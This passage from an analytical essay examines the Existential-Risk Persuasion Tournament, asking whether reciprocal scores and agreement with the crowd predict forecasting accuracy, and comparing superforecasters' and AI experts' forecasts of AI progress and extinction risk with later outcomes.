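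This isn't a strict test, because participants earned reciprocal scores on many questions and Hadshar's comparison covers only AI risk. There is also a way to rescue the explanation. Suppose participants know something about the two groups but let their own views influence their predictions, and also tend to overestimate how worried other people are. To put numbers on this, say that someone whose own forecast is *x* predicts a group with median *m* to give

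3 × √(*mx*)

The square root represents a compromise between the group's true median and the participant's own forecast, and the 3 represents the shared overestimate. Both choices are invented for illustration.

A participant whose own forecast is 3% would then predict 3.2% for the superforecasters and 9% for the experts, which are 8 times and 3 times too high. A participant whose own forecast is 0.12% would predict 0.64% and 1.8%. Her prediction is too high for the superforecasters and too low for the experts, but each is off by a factor of only 1.7. If we measure errors as ratios, no other forecast of her own would have given her a better score. Her low forecast offsets the mistake that everyone makes about other people, so she scores well without having noticed the mistake.

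If participants instead underestimated other people's worry, then by the same reasoning reciprocal scoring would have favoured those with high estimates of their own. The institute could settle which group the scoring favoured by reporting whether participants' predictions of the medians were too high or too low on average.

The predictions may have been too high because of when they were made. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 fell from 0.5% in the first stage to 0.38% among superforecasters, and from 6% to 3% among AI experts. (He puts little weight on the fall as evidence of persuasion, because the news may have reassured people about AI.) If the institute collected predictions in the first stage and compared them with the final medians, a participant who guessed the experts' original median exactly would have been twice as high as their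 final one. A less worried participant who guessed 3% would have scored better by accident. This problem doesn't arise if the institute used predictions and medians from the same stage.

### How the error measure could favour low guesses

The way the institute measured errors could also have helped less worried participants. The superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%. A guess of 0.01% is off by 0.37 percentage points and a guess of 1% is off by 0.62, so the lower guess is better. On a ratio measure, the higher guess is much better, because it is only 2.6 times too high while the lower one is 38 times too low.

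When errors are measured in percentage points, a guess can be at most 0.38 points too low, because probabilities can't be below zero, but it can be many points too high. The next table shows what happens when participants enter the same guess for both groups.

| Guess for both medians | Total error in percentage points | Error on superforecasters as a ratio | Error on AI experts as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
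| 0.01% | 3.36 | 38 times too low | 300 times too low |
| 0.1% | 3.18 | 3.8 times too low | 30 times too low |
| 1% | 2.62 | 2.6 times too high | 3 times too low |
| 10% | 16.62 | 26 times too high | 3.3 times too high |

When error is measured in percentage points, the three lower guesses score about equally well and 10% scores far worse. When it is measured as a ratio, 0.01% is by far the worst guess, and 0.1% and 10% are about equally bad.

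If participants' own views influenced their predictions, a measure based on percentage points would therefore have lowered the scores of very worried participants but hardly affected those of very unworried ones. High scorers would then tend to have low risk estimates even if worried and unworried participants were equally good at predicting others. This could explain part of the link between scores and risk estimates, but not all of it, because it doesn't explain why the best scorers' own extinction forecasts were below both groups' medians.

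A ratio measure would remove this bias, but it would favor participants who are comfortable with small probabilities, and they may also give lower forecasts. So on either measure, low forecasts could correlate with high scores for reasons unrelated to the true risk of extinction.

It is unclear from the public accounts which measure the institute used, and this affects how to interpret the superforecasters' lead. If the institute used percentage points, almost any small guess would have been very close to the superforecasters' medians for extinction from particular causes, so most of their lead must have come from other questions or from large overestimates by experts. If it used ratios, the lead suggests that superforecasters knew fairly precisely how small their colleagues' estimates were.

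The choice of measure also affects how much each question counts. Someone who predicted that the experts' median forecast for catastrophe from any cause would be 18%, when it was 20%, would be off by two percentage points. Someone who predicted zero for extinction from natural causes, when the experts' median was 0.004%, would be off by 0.004 points. If the institute simply averaged these errors, the first would count 500 times as much as the second, even though the first prediction is good and the second shows no knowledge of the experts' views. Some long-run questions also asked for quantities other than probabilities, so unless the institute scored each question separately, it must have put different kinds of error on a common scale.

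Recalculating the scores both ways would be a useful check. If high scorers still gave lower risk estimates under both measures, the lopsided errors could not be the main reason.

### Knowing the subject and knowing the people

Superforecasters predicted the experts' forecasts about as well as the experts did, without the same background. Defenders of reciprocal scoring argue that the best way to predict a well-informed group is to study what its members have studied, which implies that the experts should have had at least some advantage. The result is compatible with that argument, because most experts were predicting people in other fields and superforecasters had months to read the experts' arguments. But superforecasters did better than experts where inside knowledge of the forecasters was most useful, as critics of the method would expect.

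The high scorers' forecasts are more encouraging for defenders of reciprocal scoring. The two groups' medians for human extinction from AI by 2100 differ by a factor of eight, but the medians of their best-scoring fifths differ by a factor of less than three. For AI catastrophe, the factor falls from 5.6 to 1.6. We would expect this smaller gap if careful people in both groups had studied the same evidence and come closer to the truth.

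However, the scoring could have produced this agreement by itself. Half of each participant's task was to predict superforecasters. Experts who knew many superforecasters, or who approached forecasting as they do, had an advantage on that half and were also likely to share the superforecasters' views about risk. The highest-scoring experts would then tend to be those who most resembled superforecasters. Consistent with this, Hadshar notes that in every comparison, the median forecasts of high scorers in both groups were closer to the superforecasters' overall median than to the experts'.

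We could separate these explanations by ranking experts only on how well they predicted other experts. If the top experts were still much less worried than their colleagues, resemblance to superforecasters would be a poor explanation. If they were about as worried as their colleagues, the agreement between high scorers would mostly reflect who they had been asked to predict. The institute has the data for this. Using all the experts and all the risks would be better, since another comparison of five AI experts would leave the answer almost as uncertain as it is now.

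## Whether skill at predicting others goes with accuracy

The XPT's best reciprocal scorers thought extinction much less likely than the other participants did. If people who are good at predicting other forecasters are also good at predicting events, those low estimates deserve extra weight. If not, a reciprocal score mostly measures how well someone knows the other participants, which is no reason to trust that person's forecasts about AI.

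Hadshar states that there is evidence of a link between reciprocal scores and short-range accuracy, but that it's unclear whether the link extends to long-range forecasts. The 2021 online experiment doesn't settle even the short-range part. It compared payment rules and found that paying people to match a panel of superforecasters made them about as accurate as paying them to predict outcomes. Testing whether reciprocal scores identify accurate people would require comparing participants under the same rule, to see whether those closest to the panel were also closest to the truth. Even that would prove little here, because each participant gave one number for both purposes, so anyone close to an accurate panel was bound to be close to the truth.

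### People who agree with the crowd

The nearest evidence comes from attempts to find good forecasters quickly. According to Telling the Future's *the forecasting proficiency test*, written by a participant in the project that identified the first superforecasters, telling skill from luck takes about 100 questions, which the project needed nine months to ask. A quicker method is to check how close people's forecasts are to the crowd's, which can be done before the outcomes are known.

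Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, collected 89 correlations between forecasters' accuracy and things that might predict it, from intelligence tests to the length of their rationales. The median size was 0.23. Measures of agreement with the crowd correlated much more strongly with accuracy. The simplest, the proxy score, is the squared distance between a person's forecast, *p*, and the crowd's combined forecast, *c*.

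In one study they review, 175 people forecast 11 events in politics, economics and public health, repeating each forecast five times at three-week intervals. Proxy scores correlated with accuracy at 0.66. That figure overstates the relationship because it uses the same events for both measures. If the crowd happens to be right about an event, everyone near the crowd scores well on both. So the researchers also split the 11 events into groups of five and six, in all 462 possible ways, and compared proxy scores on one group with accuracy on the other. The average correlation fell to 0.44.

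| Measure | Questions used for the comparison | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | Same | 0.66 |
| Proxy score | Different | 0.44 |
| Share of yes-or-no judgments that match other people's | Same | 0.56 to 0.84 (rank correlations) |
| Past accuracy, excluding betting markets | Different | 0.30 to 0.75 |

The studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but 0.44 is within the range for past accuracy. In another test, which compared forecasters in pairs, the one with the better proxy score on 30 questions was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time.

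The study of 175 people also tried an "expected Brier score", the score a forecaster would get on average if the crowd's probabilities were correct. Its correlations were almost identical, at 0.66 and 0.43, but this is hardly a second piece of evidence. For a yes-or-no question the expected score is

*c*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *c*)*p*² = (*p* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*)

The last term doesn't depend on *p*, so when everyone answers the same question at the same time, the expected Brier score and the proxy score rank people in the same order.

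All of these measures use people's own forecasts, whereas the XPT's reciprocal scores used their predictions of other people's forecasts. Proxy scores reward people for holding the crowd's view, so Dana, who believed 10% but correctly predicted medians of 0.38% and 3%, would get a poor proxy score and a perfect reciprocal score. Atanasov and Himmelstein left reciprocal scoring out of their own data analysis because participants in the older tournament they used hadn't been asked to predict each other's forecasts.

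In the 11-event study, agreement with the crowd was also slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than strong ones. That makes sense, since someone far from everybody else is usually wrong, while small differences in distance among people near the middle are weak evidence of accuracy. The XPT had few obviously poor forecasters, and Hadshar's comparison concerns its best-scoring fifth.

The link must also hold for long-run questions, not just short-run ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, in which short-term and long-term calibration correlated at 0.53. Short-term and long-term discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, correlated at 0.44. Tetlock's long-term questions had to resolve in time for him to score them, so these correlations are a weak guide to accuracy on questions about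 2100.

Suppose we accept them anyway, and assume that reciprocal scores correlate with short-run accuracy as strongly as proxy scores do. If reciprocal scores carry no other information about long-run accuracy, we can multiply the correlations to estimate how strongly the two are related, which gives a correlation between 0.19 and 0.23. People in the top fifth of a normal distribution are on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so we would expect the XPT's best reciprocal scorers to be about 0.3 standard deviations better than average on long-run questions. That would justify giving their forecasts a little more weight, but not replacing the AI experts' 3% with the high scorers' 0.24%.

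### Scoring people against a better crowd

Outcomes involve luck, which is a reason to measure accuracy by distance from a crowd even when the real outcomes are available. Suppose an event with a 5% chance of happening does happen. A forecaster who said 6% gets a Brier score of 0.88, and one who said 50% gets a much better score of 0.25. Over a few dozen questions, such luck can put a weak forecaster ahead of a strong one.

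In *WOMAC* ("Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd"), Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose a competition that reduces the role of luck. To score Eli on one question, the organiser sets aside that question and all of Eli's forecasts. She uses the outcomes of the remaining questions to find the combination of other forecasters that would have been most accurate. In a simple version, this is the average of the top few percent. She then applies that combination to the original question and scores Eli by his squared distance from the result. If the combined forecast in the example is 4%, the person who said 6% scores 0.0004 and the one who said 50% scores 0.21, so the better forecaster now wins.

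Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a less noisy target makes the best forecaster more likely to win. They also found that, on real forecasting data, WOMAC scores predicted people's performance on new questions better than ordinary scores did. The method was too complex for them to analyse its incentives directly.

WOMAC supports the general idea behind reciprocal scoring, that an accurate crowd's forecast can be a better standard for scoring forecasters than the outcome. But the organiser needs outcomes on some questions to learn which forecasters to trust. The proofs also assume that the questions are of the same kind and that forecasters' errors are independent once we take the truth into account. The XPT's target groups consisted of whoever had signed up, and its long-run questions had no outcomes that the organisers could use to correct the groups' medians.

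The institute could now learn the weights from the XPT's resolved questions and apply them to its forecasts for 2100. It would be assuming that people who forecast the price of hydrogen well also forecast extinction well. And if most forecasters make the same mistake, the combined forecast contains it too, so a person who avoids it appears less accurate than those who share it.

### The first 38 outcomes

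The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts with results on the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

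The participants' combined median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. If scores were roughly normal, someone who had known and submitted that median on every question would have beaten about five in six participants. This is encouraging for reciprocal scoring, because it means that knowing the crowd's view could have made a typical forecaster more accurate.

However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast did slightly better than predicting no change, though the evidence for this is weak, and it showed no advantage over extending the trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

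It also compared short-run accuracy with beliefs about long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

This is better evidence against a strong connection than against a modest one. Identifying skill takes about a hundred questions, but there were only 38, and participants only had to answer a random subset of the short-run questions. Luck in their accuracy scores makes any correlation look weaker. Suppose the true correlation between skill and worry were 0.3, and accuracy on one set of questions had a correlation of 0.36 with accuracy on another, a figure from one of the tournaments in Atanasov and Himmelstein's review. The expected observed correlation would then be 0.3 × √0.36 = 0.18. If the reported dropout rates are right, about 110 people finished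 the XPT, and in a group that size a correlation of 0.18 falls just short of statistical significance.

Opposite results on different subjects may also have cancelled out. On most questions, people who expected little change were more accurate, but on the AI questions, people who expected rapid progress did better. If worried participants did better on AI and worse on everything else, the overall correlation could still be zero. The institute's summary doesn't break the correlations down by subject.

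### The missing comparison

The institute has reciprocal scores and short-run accuracy scores for the same people. Its summary of the results compares accuracy with group membership and risk estimates, but not with reciprocal scores, so it doesn't show whether people who predicted others well were also more accurate.

We can't tell from the correlations that the institute does describe whether forecasters with high reciprocal scores were also more accurate. High reciprocal scores went with low risk estimates, and short-run accuracy went with neither high nor low ones, but reciprocal scores and accuracy could still be correlated with each other. If reciprocal scores correlated with risk estimates at −0.5 (an invented figure) and accuracy correlated with risk estimates at zero, the correlation between reciprocal scores and accuracy could be anything from −0.87 to 0.87.

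The comparison between groups is slightly more informative. Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts but were no more accurate on the resolved questions. If reciprocal scores measured general forecasting skill well, we would expect the higher-scoring group to be more accurate. But the superforecasters' lead came entirely from predicting one another, so their scores may have reflected familiarity with their own group, even if other people's scores reflected skill.

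A useful test would look within each group and separate predictions of superforecasters' forecasts from predictions of experts' forecasts. If the superforecasters who best predicted experts' forecasts were also the most accurate on short-run questions, familiarity would be a less likely explanation, because superforecasters had no special access to the experts' views. Separate results for AI questions would also help, since both target groups turned out to be badly wrong about AI.

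### When the whole group is wrong

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The table shows the probabilities that, according to the institute, each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
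| QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the four results probabilities between 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and someone who began undecided between the two groups' views of AI progress should now favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same improvements in language models contributed to all four. If we count them as one result, the odds are closer to 3 to 1.

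If the institute had used reciprocal scoring for the Olympiad question, with 2.3% and 8.6% as the two medians, a participant who predicted both exactly would have had a perfect reciprocal score. If she had then adopted the superforecasters' median as her own forecast, her Brier score would have been 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. A participant who gave gold a 50% chance would have had a Brier score of 0.25, but his reciprocal score would have been very poor if he had also assumed that well-informed people agreed with him.

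The XPT let people predict the median without adopting it, but the reciprocal score doesn't show who knew when to depart from it.

The two groups shared errors on climate questions as well as on AI. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50, so the medians were much closer to each other than to the truth. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters were closer on both questions, which partly explains how the two groups could be equally accurate overall.

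Forecasters outside the XPT also underestimated AI progress at the time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, where results fell at the far upper end of what they had thought possible. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

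Forecasters have kept underestimating AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened, and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred. Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to a later forecasting panel run by the institute, had himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panel members expected a lower score, but AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the two companies had passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem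 in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, apparently including a Millennium Prize problem.

These forecasts differ from the XPT's and came from different samples of people, and Todd chose which ones to discuss after the results were known. They don't show how the XPT's high reciprocal scorers would have done, but they make it harder to attribute the superforecasters' errors on four benchmarks to bad luck.

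Some people expected AI to progress faster than it did. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked a scenario they had helped to write, in which AI advances extremely fast. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Todd still considered the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. Yet anyone who held such views in early 2025 would have looked like a poor forecaster of AI on a proxy score, which is calculated without using outcomes.

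### Why fast progress doesn't settle the extinction estimates

The experts were closer than the superforecasters on AI progress, but that doesn't establish that their 3% forecast for extinction is closer to the truth than the superforecasters' 0.38%. A forecast of extinction depends on how likely very capable AI is and how likely extinction is if such AI arrives. Benchmark results are mostly evidence about the first.

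The survey after the tournament lets us roughly separate disagreement about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive by 2070 from disagreement about what would happen afterwards. Hadshar reports that the respondents' median forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100 had been 0.225% among superforecasters and 2% among AI experts, a ratio of about nine. Their medians for extinction if AGI arrives by 2070 were 1% and 6%. If we ignore extinction caused by AI without AGI, and the slightly different definitions of extinction, dividing each group's first figure by its second implies a probability of AGI by 2070 of 22.5% for superforecasters and 33% for experts. The groups therefore differ by a factor of about 1.5 on whether AGI arrives and a factor of six on what happens afterwards.

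The split depends on the definition of advanced AI. The survey also included a question about "transformative AI", defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. Assuming transformative AI, the medians were 1% and 3%, and the same calculation gives a factor of three for each part. Under this definition, fast progress would matter more to the disagreement, but only if it also sped up the economy. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

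Several arguments in the XPT teams' rationales don't depend on how quickly AI improves. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, that killing them all would be extremely difficult, and that humans would defend themselves. An AI system winning a mathematics medal early doesn't refute any of this. Other arguments become stronger when progress is fast. Some teams worried that AI safety wasn't keeping up with AI development, and that people would struggle to stay in control if AI advanced suddenly. Someone who accepts those arguments has reason to raise her estimate of the risk of extinction after the benchmark results, but she can't tell from the results how much to raise it.

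One of the XPT's next tests has the same limit. In 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute will check whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, that would support the experts' view of how soon such AI arrives, but it would not show whether the AI is likely to kill everyone.
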